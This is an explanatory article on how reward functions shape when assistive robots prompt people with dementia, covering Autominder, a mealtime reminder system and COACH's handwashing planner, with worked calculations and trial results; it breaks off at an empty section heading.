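# Reward design for robots that assist people with dementia: emotional wellbeing and minimal help

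## Help with daily tasks in dementia, and how a robot learns from rewards

Dementia is a decline in memory, attention, language or other mental abilities that is severe enough to interfere with everyday life. Its most common cause is Alzheimer's disease. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 6.9 million Americans aged 65 and over have Alzheimer's or a related dementia, and that their carers typically give more than 21 hours of help a week for four years or longer. Much of that help is with ordinary tasks such as dressing, cooking, shopping and taking medicine. Engineers have been building robots that could give some of this help, mostly by talking. The robot reminds, encourages or explains, and the person does the task.

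Some of these robots learn when to speak and how much to say through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring high numbers. A rule called the reward function produces the number. In dementia care, it usually has to account for the person's mood, whether the task gets finished, and whether the robot helps no more than necessary. These aims often conflict, and whoever writes the reward function decides in advance which take priority.

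### Where a task breaks down

Making a cup of tea takes perhaps eight steps, and dementia can stop a person before they start or at any step. Clinicians in the focus groups for *A Mixed Reality Cognitive Orthosis to Support Older Adults* named four main difficulties: remembering that a task needs doing, starting it, keeping one's place in it, and planning it. One clinician described people who wash the same part of the body two or three times. *Characteristics of care methods for daily life disabilities in Alzheimer's type dementia* attributes such difficulties first to problems with attention, and then to problems with executive function, the ability to start, plan and carry out an action and adjust when something unexpected happens.

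Starting a task seems harder to support than continuing one. In *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia*, Cannings, Brookman and colleagues (2024) tested tablet prompts in people's homes. Spoken instructions helped more than tones or pictures, and frequent reminders kept people at a multistep task for longer. But people still often needed their carer's help to start.

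A person with dementia who loses track of a task may become frustrated, and may then snap at the helper or lose focus on the task. How often this happens depends on the stage of the illness. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues, 2026) describes people in the early stage of Alzheimer's as mostly able to look after themselves with gentle reminders. In the middle stage, they often need step-by-step prompting and may become agitated or refuse care. In the late stage, they depend on others entirely. A robot that can only talk is therefore most useful in the first two stages.

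The same person's preferences, abilities and moods can also shift quickly, as Kubota and Riek (2021) warn in *Methods for Robot Behavior Adaptation for Cognitive Neurorehabilitation*, so a robot cannot rely on one fixed amount of help from day to day.

### Graded help

Occupational therapists, who help people keep doing everyday activities, have long had a method for giving help in measured amounts. Several of the robots adapt this method from the Performance Assessment of Self-Care Skills (PASS). PASS has 26 tasks divided into 163 subtasks, according to RehabMeasures' *Performance Assessment of Self-Care Skills*. The therapist watches the person attempt a task, steps in only when needed, and tries the least assistive prompt first. The independence score depends on the number and strength of the prompts the person needed.

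PASS has ten assistance levels. Yuan and colleagues use the lowest four, with these definitions and examples:

| Assistance level | What the helper does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | Leaves the person to it | (silence) |
| Verbal supportive | Encourages | "Keep at it" |
| Verbal non-directive | Gives a cue, often a question, without telling the person exactly what to do | "Is there anything missing?" |
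| Verbal directive | Tells the person what to do | "Check the recipe again" |

The levels above these require physical action, so *Developing Computational Models of Social Assistance to Guide Socially Assistive Robots* (2019) stops at the three kinds of speech. Wilson (2022), in *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots*, adds gestures as a further step for his robot.

In *Examining the impact of familiarity on faucet usability for older adults*, the mildest prompt was a cue, "Can you turn on the water?", which left the person to work out how. The next was an instruction, "Try pulling the lever toward you".

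Minimal help is the least intrusive assistance that lets the person complete the task. Over-assistance is help given when the person could have managed with less or none. Starting at the bottom of the scale and working up is a sensible way to find the minimum, but a hint is not enough for some errors. In *When minimal assistance is not enough*, occupational therapists observed 40 older adults doing household tasks, and some of the errors were critical enough to call for explicit, direct instruction.

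### A calm person and an independent one

Carparelli, Oyebode and Riley (2025), in *Family carers and the provision of person-centred dementia care*, interviewed 30 people who were caring for a spouse or partner. Many of them made an effort to limit their help. For example, they left medicine where their partner would see it, or asked a question when an order would have been quicker. They did this out of respect and to keep their partner active. Another concern is that doing too much for people makes them lose abilities they still have, which *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence* discusses as "excess disability". Yet the same carers also wanted to spare their partners distress. One spoke of a balance between letting her husband work things out and "not just letting him struggle and get upset".

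Another carer's husband would start making tea, lose track of why he was doing it, and stand staring at it. She usually got a cold cup of tea, or one with a spoonful of coffee in it. Suppose he is standing there now, with the teabag on the counter. Telling him "Put the teabag in the cup" ends the confusion at once, but he is then following an order. If the helper waits, he may notice the teabag and carry on, which is the best outcome because he makes the tea himself. Or he may realise that he is stuck and become upset, and the helper has to give the instruction anyway. Asking "What goes in the cup?" gives him more help than waiting but less than an instruction.

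Nobody in that kitchen knows how it will turn out, though a wife can guess from decades of living with her husband. More help doesn't always make the person calmer. One of the carers found that her partner got short-tempered when she stepped in too soon. Carparelli and colleagues conclude that some of these dilemmas have no correct solution. Carers can accept this and decide afresh each time, but a robot that learns from rewards needs someone to specify the trade-off in numbers before it starts.

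### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical model for such a robot is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) sets out its parts, which fit the kitchen example fairly easily. At each time step, a *state* describes the situation, such as "confused, kettle boiled". The robot takes an *action*: wait, encourage, hint or instruct. The situation then moves to a new state, and the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible new state depends only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that matters, such as how often the robot has already prompted, has to be part of the state.

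A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. The robot's task is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 that comes ten steps after the next one counts for about 6. With γ near 0, almost only the next reward counts, so the robot favors whatever ends the person's confusion immediately. For the robot to learn to wait before helping, γ must be near 1, because the benefit of waiting comes later.

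Q-learning is a common way to find a good policy. The program keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action. The entry is an estimate of the return if the robot takes action a in state s and chooses the best-rated actions after that. After every step the program corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in that state. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate from this step and the old value in the table. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the program adds to the old value.

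This example uses α = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the settings of Yuan and colleagues, and some invented values. The man is confused, and the entry for giving a hint in that state is 3.5. The robot hints, he picks up the teabag, and the reward is 4. He is now on track, a state whose best entry is 10. The bracket comes to 4 + 0.95 × 10 − 3.5 = 10, and 5% of that is 0.5, so the entry for hinting rises to 4. Next time the hint fails. The reward is −2, he is still confused, and the best entry for that state is 6, for instructing him. The bracket comes to −2 + 0.95 × 6 − 4 = −0.3, so the entry falls to 3.985. The drop is small because the robot can still instruct him one step later.

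At this point the table rates instructing (6) higher than hinting (about 4). That may be right, or the program may have too little experience with hints. To find out, it has to try actions that look worse. The usual method is to pick a random action some fixed share of the time, often one step in ten, and the best-rated action otherwise. Random choices are harmless in a board game, but a robot that makes them while helping a confused man in a kitchen will sometimes say the wrong thing to him on purpose.

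### What the robot cannot see

All of this assumes that the robot knows the state, but it can only observe behaviour, a problem engineers call partial observability. A man standing still at the counter may be thinking, may have forgotten the tea, or may be quietly furious, and the right action differs in each case. Wilson's robot looks for clues in speech and gaze. For example, a glance from the task to the robot while the robot is silent can be a request for help or just for confirmation. The more thorough approach is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the robot keeps a probability for each possible state and updates it with each observation. Suppose "thinking" and "forgotten" are equally likely at first, and a man who has forgotten falls silent 80% of the time, against 40% for one who is thinking. After a silence, the probability that he has forgotten rises to two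 thirds. The simpler approach is to make one best guess and act as if it were true. In a simulated session by Yuan and colleagues, the person with dementia asked what to do next because the task was unclear, but the robot attributed the question to forgetfulness. Mood is at least as hard to read, and any misreading leads to errors in a reward that depends on it.

### Weights set an exchange rate

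The reward is one number, so a designer with several aims has to add them up. The usual way is a weighted sum, in which each aim counts by a fixed number, its *weight*. Here is an invented reward function with two terms:

r = −5 × (the person is upset) − 1 × (the robot instructs)

Each bracket is 1 if its condition is true in that step and 0 if not. The second term is an *assistance penalty*, a negative reward for helping. Together the weights set an *exchange rate*, under which the robot will give as many as five instructions to prevent one step of upset. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so multiplying both by ten does not change the best policy.

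In the counter example, that ratio determines how much risk the robot should accept. Instructing the man carries a penalty of 1. Suppose that if the robot waits, he becomes upset for one step with probability p and otherwise continues alone. Waiting then carries an average penalty of 5p, so the robot should wait only if p is below 20%. If the assistance penalty were 4 instead of 1, it should wait at any risk below 80%. Removing the assistance penalty gives the man's independence no value, so the robot should instruct him whenever there is any risk of upset.

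The threshold depends on how long the man stays upset as well as on the weights. If he typically stays upset for three steps, the penalty for waiting is about 15p, and with the original weights the threshold falls from 20% to about 7%. The same reward function can therefore make a robot wait with one person and step in too readily with another.

### Why robots practise on simulated people

Most reinforcement learning for social robots takes place in simulation, as Akalin and Loutfi note, and the reasons for this are especially strong in dementia care. One reason is the amount of practice required. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot for conversations about memories over 45,000 sessions, which would take a real person 123 years at one session a day. Another reason is safety, because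 the robot takes random actions and makes mistakes as it practices, and a person with dementia may find these hard to cope with. In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) tested a medication robot with healthy adults first, partly for ethical reasons, even though it was not learning by trial and error.

Recordings of real care could in principle replace some of the robot's practice, but they are scarce. Collecting them is slow and expensive, and raises problems of privacy and consent. The most important moments, such as a refusal or a dangerous mistake, are also rare.

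So the robot learns on a simulated person, a computer model that becomes confused, recovers or grows angry with probabilities a researcher chose, or that uses a language model to act out such moods. In the simulator study from 2026, 14 dementia-care experts rated 112 turns of simulated behaviour as moderately to highly plausible, although the simulated person sometimes behaved in ways that didn't fit the task or the setting. A robot can do well in simulation and still fail in real care, according to the same study. For example, if the model contains no chance that an instruction annoys the man in the kitchen, the robot will learn that instructions are always safe.

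## Reminders for medicine and meals: a cost for every reminder

Reminder systems help people remember to start an activity, such as making tea. They decide only whether to say anything and when, which is a simpler choice than the one facing a helper who assists during the activity. Rudary, Singh and Pollack (2004), in *Adaptive Cognitive Orthotics*, trained such a system by reinforcement learning, with a reward function of only four numbers. They started from Autominder, which ran on a mobile robot called Pearl and told older adults with mild to moderate memory impairment when an activity was due. Autominder then left them to do it, whereas COACH prompts people through the steps of washing their hands.

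### Four aims and a hand-written score

Autominder's reminders came from a component called the Personalized Cognitive Orthotic. In *A Plan-Based Personalized Cognitive Orthotic*, McCarthy and Pollack (2002) gave it four aims: to keep the person aware of the day's plan, and to avoid making the day less efficient, annoying the person, or making them too reliant on the system.

Sounding an alarm for every activity at its earliest possible time meets only the first aim. *Autominder*, by Pollack, Brown and colleagues, gives examples of the problems this causes. An alarm interrupts a favourite television programme, or one alarm sends a woman to take her medicine and another sends her to the toilet just after she has sat down again. These alarms also never give her the chance to start an activity herself.

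Autominder was more flexible. Suppose she needs a reminder to use the toilet every three hours, and the next one is due at 11:00. If the robot detects her going into the bathroom for a few minutes at 10:40, it drops the 11:00 reminder and moves the next one to about 13:40. If her programme runs from 13:30 to 14:00, the robot reminds her at 13:25 instead.

The component started with a reminder for everything, edited the list by fixed rules, and kept the version with the highest score. One rule deleted reminders for things the person seldom forgot. Another spread eight reminders to drink water over the day. McCarthy and Pollack wrote the scoring formula by hand. A list scored higher if it had fewer reminders. It also scored higher if reminders came after the time when the person usually acted, since this gave the person a chance to act independently. A list that lacked a reminder for a critical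 activity scored minus infinity.

Someone has to rewrite such rules for each person, and again when the person's memory gets worse. Rudary and colleagues let the program learn when to remind the person, but kept Autominder's method for working out which reminders make sense at a given moment.

### Which reminders are possible now

The larger of their two test plans has 15 activities, including six doses of medicine. The first dose is due between 6:00 and 7:00. Breakfast must start between 6:30 and 8:00, and at least 30 minutes after that dose. The second dose is due between 9:00 and 10:00, and 2.5 to 3.5 hours after the first. Cleaning the kitchen can happen in the early morning or the evening. Someone has to write all this down in advance. Holder and Cook (2013), in *Automated activity-aware prompting for activity initiation*, tried to avoid this by learning the usual times of activities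 from sensors in the home.

Each event shifts the rest of the day. If the person takes the first dose at 6:50, breakfast cannot start before 7:20 and the second dose cannot come before 9:20. The either/or constraints make these shifts hard to compute because the number of combinations can grow exponentially. The program picks one option from each constraint, checks whether the resulting day is possible, and collects up to 20 possible days. In each one, it looks for activities whose time window is open and whose required earlier activities are complete. The robot may remind the person of any of these activities or stay silent. In this example, breakfast is not one of them at 7:00, so the robot cannot suggest it then, even when choosing at random.

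### What a reminder costs

The program calculates the rewards at the end of the day, when it is clear what the person did and when:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot gives a reminder | −0.6 |
| An activity starts or ends with all its constraints met | +1 |
| An activity starts or ends on time, but a prerequisite is missing | +0.1 |
| An activity starts or ends in breach of a time limit | −1 |

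The return is the plain sum of the day's rewards. An activity done properly earns +2 (+1 for its start and +1 for its end), and a forgotten activity earns 0. Each reminder carries a penalty of 0.6, so the reward for one completed activity offsets the penalty for about 3.3 reminders (2 / 0.6).

Suppose that without a reminder the person forgets an activity with probability f. A reminder in advance guarantees the activity, for a return of 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Silence brings 2(1 − f) on average. The reminder pays if

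1.4 > 2(1 − f), that is, if f > 0.3.

This threshold assumes that the person always obeys a reminder, that someone who remembers an activity does it on time, that the sensors are always accurate, and that nothing else in the plan depends on the activity. It also assumes that the robot must decide before it can see whether the person will act without a reminder.

The threshold changes when these assumptions fail. If the first dose of medicine is a prerequisite for the second, forgetting the first reduces the reward by 2 for that dose and by another 1.8 for the second, which now earns 0.2 instead of 2. The total loss is 3.8, so an advance reminder for the first dose is worthwhile once the risk of forgetting it reaches about 16%.

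Apart from such links, every activity counts the same, so a dose of medicine and a game of bingo each earn +2. McCarthy and Pollack's scoring, by contrast, ruled out any list missing a critical reminder. A designer who thought a dose ten times as important could give it +20, which would lower the threshold to 3%. The penalty for lateness is also odd, because a lunch that starts after its deadline gets −1 for its start and so scores no better than no lunch, even if its end earns +1.

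### The simulated person

Rudary and colleagues tested the system only on a simulated person with four adjustable settings. Forgetfulness is the probability of forgetting each activity. Punctuality sets whether the person tends to act early or late in the time window, and variability sets how much this differs from day to day. Annoyance is the number of minutes that must pass after one reminder before the person will respond to another. Reminders work immediately unless they come too soon after the last one, in which case the person skips the activity.

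Most of the experiments used a small plan with four activities: going to the living room, watching television, going to the kitchen and playing bingo. A perfect day without reminders earns a reward of 8, and each necessary reminder subtracts 0.6. In most runs, the program learned from days on which the robot had given reminders at random.

| Simulated person | Best policy | Best daily return | Days of data needed |
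|---|---|---|---|
| Always forgets two activities | Remind of those two | 6.8 | 10 |
| The same, but ignores a reminder within 9 minutes of the last | Remind of those two, far enough apart | 6.8 | About 20 |
| Always forgets two, forgets the others 25% of the time | Remind early of the first two, and of the others only at the last moment | About 6.5 | About 10 |
| Has slept well and forgets nothing | Stay silent | 8.0 | 1 |
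| Has slept badly and forgets everything | Remind of all four | 5.6 | 10 to 20 |

(The 6.5 follows from the weights; the other returns are the published ones.)

The 25% in the third row is below the 30% threshold, but a reminder can still be worthwhile if the robot waits. For an activity with f = 0.25, an advance reminder brings an expected reward of 1.4, and never reminding brings 1.5. A reminder at the end of the time window, given only if the person has not acted, brings 2 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.85. Waiting is minimal help, and the robot learned it from the −0.6 penalty alone. It works so well partly because the simulated person obeys at once, whereas someone who needs ten minutes to get out of a chair would miss the window.

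In another experiment, the person's forgetfulness jumped on day 50, as it might after a mild stroke, and then rose gradually until they forgot everything. The program retrained every ten days on data from the previous 50 days. The return dipped after the jump and recovered as the robot adapted. It then declined slowly because a more forgetful person needs more reminders. With the 15-activity plan, the robot took about 30 days to learn to give early reminders for the four activities the person forgot and none for the other eleven.

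Rudary and colleagues planned to start with a sensible default policy in real homes instead of random reminders. The policy would give more reminders for activities people are likely to forget.

### Annoyance and dependence

The model represents the person's mood only as annoyance, which matters only because it makes reminders fail. The second person in the table is easily irritated, but the best return is the same as for the first, because irritability doesn't lower the return once the robot has learned to space its reminders. The robot would get the same return from someone who resents every reminder but obeys as from someone who is grateful for them.

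Rudary and colleagues warn that people could become dependent on reminders, but their simulated person cannot, because the number of past reminders has no effect on how much the person forgets. A more realistic simulated person would not fix this, because the return covers a single day and dependence would develop over months. The −0.6 penalty discourages unnecessary reminders in general, but it is not based on any estimate of the harm they do. If reminders did weaken someone's memory, the robot would respond to the extra forgetting with more reminders, and its record would look much like the successful adaptation after day 50.

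### Reminders in two real homes

A recent trial casts doubt on the assumptions about sensors and obedience. In *Remindful*, Lai and Mihailidis (2026) put reminder tablets in the homes of two people with dementia, for four weeks in one home and eight in the other. The first household acknowledged 120 of 144 reminders, and the second, a married couple, acknowledged 252 of 979.

These taps did not reliably show whether a task had been done. In the first home, the man sometimes marked a task as done when he had not done it. In the second, the husband sometimes did a task after the reminder had timed out, and the couple were often away at appointments. Two homes are too few to show how common such errors are, but the errors could badly mislead a robot that learns from taps. If it counted a tap as a completed activity and everything else as a failure, the average reward from a reminder in the second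 home would be 2 × 0.26 = 0.52, less than its cost of 0.6, so the robot would learn to stop giving reminders. Yet the wife, who said "It's a reminder for me, not for him," found the reminders useful because they prompted her to check on her husband.

Some reminders also upset him. When the tablet asked about a task he believed he had finished, he would say things like "I'm telling you I did it and you said I didn't do it". The 2004 reward function would give that reminder the same 0.6 penalty as a welcome one.

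### Light, music or a voice at mealtimes

The 2004 system learned when to remind but used a fixed form for each reminder. *Effective Interaction Strategies for Adaptive Reminding* (Weber and Pollack, 2007) proposed learning the form too. For example, the system could learn whether a sound or a picture works better, or whether a person can follow "prepare breakfast" or needs to be told to open the refrigerator and take out the eggs.

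A system from the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences learns which signals to use to remind people with early dementia who forget to eat and drink. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered AI for Dementia Care*, gave it six signals at three levels of intensity. Scent and music are low, light and images are medium, and voice and video are high. At each meal the system picks one signal from each level, which makes eight possible combinations, and starts with the low-intensity one. If the person has not started eating after ten minutes, it moves up a level. After the third signal, it stops until the next meal.

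The state is the current meal (breakfast, lunch or dinner). The reward is 1 if the person eats or responds, and 0 otherwise. This is a contextual bandit problem, which here means that each choice is judged only by its result at that meal.

Of the six learning methods that Chang and colleagues compared, contextual Thompson sampling did best. It counts each combination's successes and failures separately for each meal. Before a meal, it draws a random number for every combination from a distribution based on those counts, and uses the combination with the highest number. The numbers vary widely for a combination with little history, so it is sometimes chosen, but a combination that has often failed rarely is. The method therefore experiments less as evidence builds up, whereas a robot that acts randomly one time in ten keeps experimenting at the same rate.

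All the tests used simulated people. When the simulated person responded to a single favourite signal at each meal, the method reached nearly perfect results in about 50 meals, or 17 days. This is a modest achievement, because each signal appears in four of the eight combinations and random choice would already succeed at half the meals. The more useful result is that the method recovered within about 50 meals when the favourite signal suddenly changed. When a simulated person stopped responding altogether, no choice of signal could help, and Chang and colleagues suggest treating such a lack of response as a warning to carers.

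Unlike the 2004 reward function, this one has no assistance penalty. A meal earns 1 whether it starts after soft music alone or after music, a light and a video. None of the eight actions is to do nothing, so the system cannot learn whether someone would eat lunch without a signal. If they would, the system still attributes the meal to the signal. Only the fixed order of the signals, which the designers chose with carers' advice, limits how much help the system gives.

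*Intelligent Home Care Environment for Dementia Care* describes the next step, a prototype that Chang, Kramer and colleagues showed to six care professionals in a demonstration home in Arnhem. No people with dementia have tried it yet. The professionals liked the idea of adapting to each person, but warned that a different signal every day could be confusing. This is a problem because the method learns by varying the signals over about 50 meals, and the reward includes no penalty for changing them. The professionals also said that some people with early dementia resist being told what to do. The prototype has a "Stop" button for ending the reminders, but the published reward has no separate value for pressing it, so an angry refusal counts the same as an unnoticed signal.

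## Handwashing with spoken prompts: independence against the carer's time

A reminder can get people with dementia to the sink, but many then lose their place while washing their hands. A carer usually stands beside them and tells them the next step. COACH (Cognitive Orthosis for Assisting aCtivities in the Home), a system from Toronto, does part of this job. A camera above the sink follows the person's hands, a computer estimates which step they have reached, and a recorded voice prompts them if they seem stuck. If the prompts don't work, the system calls the carer.

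*Assisting Persons With Dementia During Handwashing* (Hoey, 2007) describes a trade-off between getting the person's hands clean, preserving their independence and limiting the burden on the carer. A carer can nearly always get the hands clean, but this takes up the carer's time. Prompts from a machine save the carer time but leave the person less to work out alone. Without prompts or the carer's help, the person can work everything out alone, but their hands may stay dirty.

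The first version of COACH followed hand-coded rules. In a trial with 10 people with dementia, they completed about 25% more steps without the carer's help when the system was on. In 2005, Boger, Poupart and colleagues replaced the rules with a Markov decision process and a reward function in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*.

### Planning instead of learning

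COACH does not learn from its rewards. It is a planning system: the designers supply the probability of every outcome in advance, and a program calculates the best policy before anyone uses the sink. The calculation resembles Q-learning, but it uses those probabilities where Q-learning uses experience:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. The program keeps recalculating every entry from the others until the values settle, which took 64 minutes for the simpler of two versions. At the sink, COACH only has to look up the action for the current state.

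A planner needs no trial and error, but its policy is only as good as the probabilities it is given. In a longer journal paper on the simpler version, Boger, Hoey and colleagues explain that one of them wrote the probabilities by hand after watching a professional carer guide ten people with dementia through handwashing.

COACH plans rather than learns, but it is a precursor of later robots that do learn, because a learning program could use its reward function unchanged. Several later designs use its idea of penalising assistance more heavily when the prompt is stronger.

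### The state and the twenty actions

| What the state records | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Where the hands are | Tap, soap, towel, sink, water, away |
| Whether the water is running | Yes, no |
| Last step completed, and furthest step reached | 11 points in the wash |
| Whether the current step is a repeat, and whether the person is getting anywhere with it | Yes, no |
| Prompts given for this step | 0, 1, 2, 3 or more |
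| Time steps waited since the last prompt | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or more |
| What the last prompt was about, and how detailed it was | Six tasks, three levels |
| How often the person has gone back to an earlier step | 0, 1, 2, 3 or more |
| How responsive the person is to prompts | Low, high (hidden from the system) |

These variables combine into about 25 million states without responsiveness and 50 million with it. Several of the variables record the past, as a Markov model requires. In COACH's model, the longer the system stays silent, the less likely the person is to complete the step alone. Each failed prompt also lowers the chance that the person will complete the step at all.

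The system has 20 actions. Eighteen are prompts, one at each of three assistance levels for each of six tasks: turning the water on, wetting the hands, using the soap, rinsing, turning the water off and drying. A general prompt might be "Use the soap" and a moderate one "Use the pink soap". A specific one adds the person's name and the soap's location. The other two are to do nothing and to call the carer.

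### What the 2005 weights imply

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The person finishes washing | +300 |
| The person completes a step for the first time | +3 |
| General prompt | −4 |
| Moderate prompt | −5 |
| Specific prompt | −7 |
| Call to the carer | −1000 (in the tests) |

Because only the first completion of a step counts, the system gains nothing from a person who soaps and rinses over and over.

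The reward for completing a step is 3 and the penalty for even the mildest prompt is 4, so a single step never offsets a prompt. (In the journal paper the mildest penalty is 3, so the two are equal if the prompt is certain to work.) Prompting is worthwhile only because it raises the chance that the person finishes, and a small rise is enough. A general prompt must add more than 4/300, or 1.3 percentage points, to that chance, and a specific prompt more than 2.3 points.

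Finishing is therefore worth 75 general prompts or about 43 specific ones (300 / 7). In the 2004 reminder system, a completed activity was worth only 3.3 reminders. Even divided over six steps, COACH's reward for finishing offsets 7 to 12 prompts per step.

COACH doesn't talk constantly, though, because it can always prompt later. Suppose a person standing at the soap has a 60% chance of using it unprompted in the next few seconds. A general prompt now carries a penalty of 4. Waiting, and prompting only if necessary, carries an average penalty of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is 2.4 less. But if the delay lowers the person's chance of finishing by one percentage point, it reduces the expected reward by 3, and COACH should speak at once. Discounting also favours prompting sooner, because with γ = 0.99, receiving the reward of 300 for finishing one time step later reduces its value by 3.

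The prompt penalties also determine when to start with a mild prompt. Suppose COACH can repeat a specific prompt until it works, and delay carries no penalty. Trying one general prompt first is then worthwhile only if it works at least 4/7 (57%) as often as a specific one. With the journal paper's penalty of 3 for a general prompt, the threshold falls to 43%. So a one-point difference in this penalty can decide whether a person hears a general or a specific prompt first. According to the journal paper, the policy generally began with the mildest prompt and added detail only if the person didn't respond.

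Boger and colleagues name low frustration as one of the system's aims, but the published model's state has no variable for frustration and no reward depends on it. The system receives the same 300 for clean hands whether the wash was pleasant or left the person furious. The prompt penalties may reduce frustration indirectly if the person dislikes being told what to do.

### The price of calling the carer

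A call to the carer ends the session and, in the model, always gets the hands clean, so a call with penalty C is worth 300 − C. Boger and colleagues note in the journal paper that C should normally be below 300, because otherwise the system would do better to stay silent forever than to call. Below 300, C determines how long the system should let the person struggle before calling the carer.

Suppose the person will finish with probability p if COACH carries on, and further prompts reduce the reward by 20. Carrying on is then worth 300p − 20. If the penalty for calling the carer, C, is 150, a call is worth 150, so COACH should call if p is below about 57%. If C is 50, a call is worth 250, and COACH should call if p is below 90%. With the lower penalty, COACH calls the carer in many sessions that the person would probably have finished alone.

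The researchers wanted to compare the system with a human carer, who had nobody else to call, so they set the penalty for calling a carer at 1000, large enough that the system would never do so. The figure therefore does not reflect how anyone valued a carer's time.

### Waiting when the system is unsure

The simpler 2005 version assumes that COACH observes the state exactly. The fuller version, a partially observable Markov decision process, assumes that the camera reports the correct hand position only 75% of the time. It estimates the person's responsiveness, which it cannot observe directly, from their behaviour.

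This changes when the system should speak. Suppose COACH told a woman to dry her hands two time steps ago, and she hasn't. The fuller policy repeats the prompt if she is probably responsive and waits if she is probably slow to respond. The simpler policy repeats the prompt in both cases, which risks annoying her.

Waiting also gives the camera time to detect what the person has done. Suppose COACH cannot detect whether the man at the sink has used the soap. A prompt carries a penalty of 4, plus another 10 if he has already used the soap, because the prompt would confuse him. Waiting a moment carries a penalty of 1 and reveals whether he has used it. (The 10 and the 1 are invented.) If the chance that he needs the prompt is 50%, the average penalty is 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 for speaking now and 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 for waiting. COACH should speak at once only if the chance that he needs the prompt is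 above about 93%.

In simulation, the fuller policy earned an average return of 100.1, and the simpler policy, which treats the most likely state as certain, earned 95.6. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) compared a later version with more alternatives, on a different reward scale. The planned policy averaged 4.8, hand-written thresholds 4.6, acting on the most likely state 2.9, always staying silent 0.5, and always calling the carer −105. The differences among the first three were not significant, so planning had little measurable advantage over sensible rules. For the most capable simulated people, always staying silent scored 9.7 and the planned policy 8.3, because the planned policy sometimes gave help they didn't need.

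### Thirty carers judge the prompts

Before trying the new system on people with dementia, the researchers filmed someone with long experience of dementia playing a person with the condition at a sink. In some recordings, a professional carer guided him as she saw fit. In others, she read out the prompts that the simpler policy chose, so that the voice was the same in all the recordings. A researcher entered the position of his hands manually, because the test concerned only the choice of prompts.

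Thirty other professional carers watched three washes of each kind without knowing that a computer was involved. They rated whether the prompts named the right step, gave the right detail, left enough time and came often enough, and whether the guidance was effective overall. The human carer did significantly better on every criterion. The 2005 paper states that the system scored higher in 28 of 150 comparisons, but the journal paper shows that it tied in 17 of these and scored higher in 11, none of which concerned overall effectiveness.

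The raters' comments are more useful than the scores. Seventeen stressed giving the person enough time, which a designer might expect because the weights penalise even the slightest risk of not finishing more than they penalise a prompt. Twelve wanted prompts that suit the individual's abilities, and eleven mentioned praise, politeness or a friendly voice, though the reward function doesn't account for tone.

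### Six people with dementia

The reward function had changed by the next trial, though Hoey and colleagues describe it without giving numbers. Finishing still earned a large reward, and specific prompts were still penalised more than mild ones. The 2005 paper had justified that difference by the time specific prompts take, but the reason was now that they make people feel less independent. The penalties for prompts and for calls to the carer were larger if the person seemed aware of what to do. A second prompt straight after the first carried an extra penalty, which Hoey's 2007 slides label "pestering". This is the closest that COACH's reward function came to accounting for the person's mood.

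Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, tested this version with six residents of a care home in Toronto. Each resident washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. For the first two weeks, a carer helped as usual. For the next two, COACH gave the prompts while the carer waited outside, coming in if the system called her or if she saw a need. The researchers then repeated both two-week phases, which helps to separate the effect of the system from the effect of practice.

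A wash had five essential steps. The table gives averages per wash, first without COACH and then with it.

| Person | Level of dementia | Steps done without the carer's help | Interactions with the carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 73 | Moderate | 4.95 → 5.00 | 0.11 → 0 |
| Woman, 92 | Moderate | 4.10 → 5.00 | 1.95 → 0 |
| Man, 81 | Moderate | 3.60 → 4.53 | 4.10 → 1.33 |
| Woman, 87 | Moderate | 5.00 → 5.00 | 0.15 → 0 |
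| Woman, 89 | Moderate | 4.57 → 5.00 | 2.05 → 1.94 |
| Woman, 88 | Severe | 0.38 → 1.33 | 15.19 → 15.56 |

For the five people with moderate dementia, interactions with the carer fell by about 60%. Most of this drop came from the 92-year-old woman and the 81-year-old man. The women aged 73 and 87 hardly needed help to begin with.

The 89-year-old woman consistently skipped the soap. When COACH prompted her, she often answered "No thank you, I don't want to", and she used soap only when a human told her to. This is hard to reconcile with her score of 5 out of 5 for independent steps. The woman with severe dementia did more steps herself when COACH was on, but the carer had just as much work. In the last two weeks, she didn't complete a step in response to any of the system's 40 correct prompts.

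The trial counted a step as fully independent if the person completed it without the carer's help, even after three prompts from COACH. This measured the carer's workload quite well, but it could not show whether people did more for themselves.

The prompts explain only part of the gain. Over roughly 120 washes with the system on, the six people completed about 65 more steps without the carer than their usual rate would predict. Mihailidis and colleagues counted only 30 steps that followed from a prompt. They suggest that waiting longer also helped, because people sometimes carried on by themselves after a pause longer than most carers would tolerate. Leaving people alone at the sink for a while might have produced much of the same gain, but the trial had no phase in which they washed alone without prompts.

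### More wrong prompts than right ones

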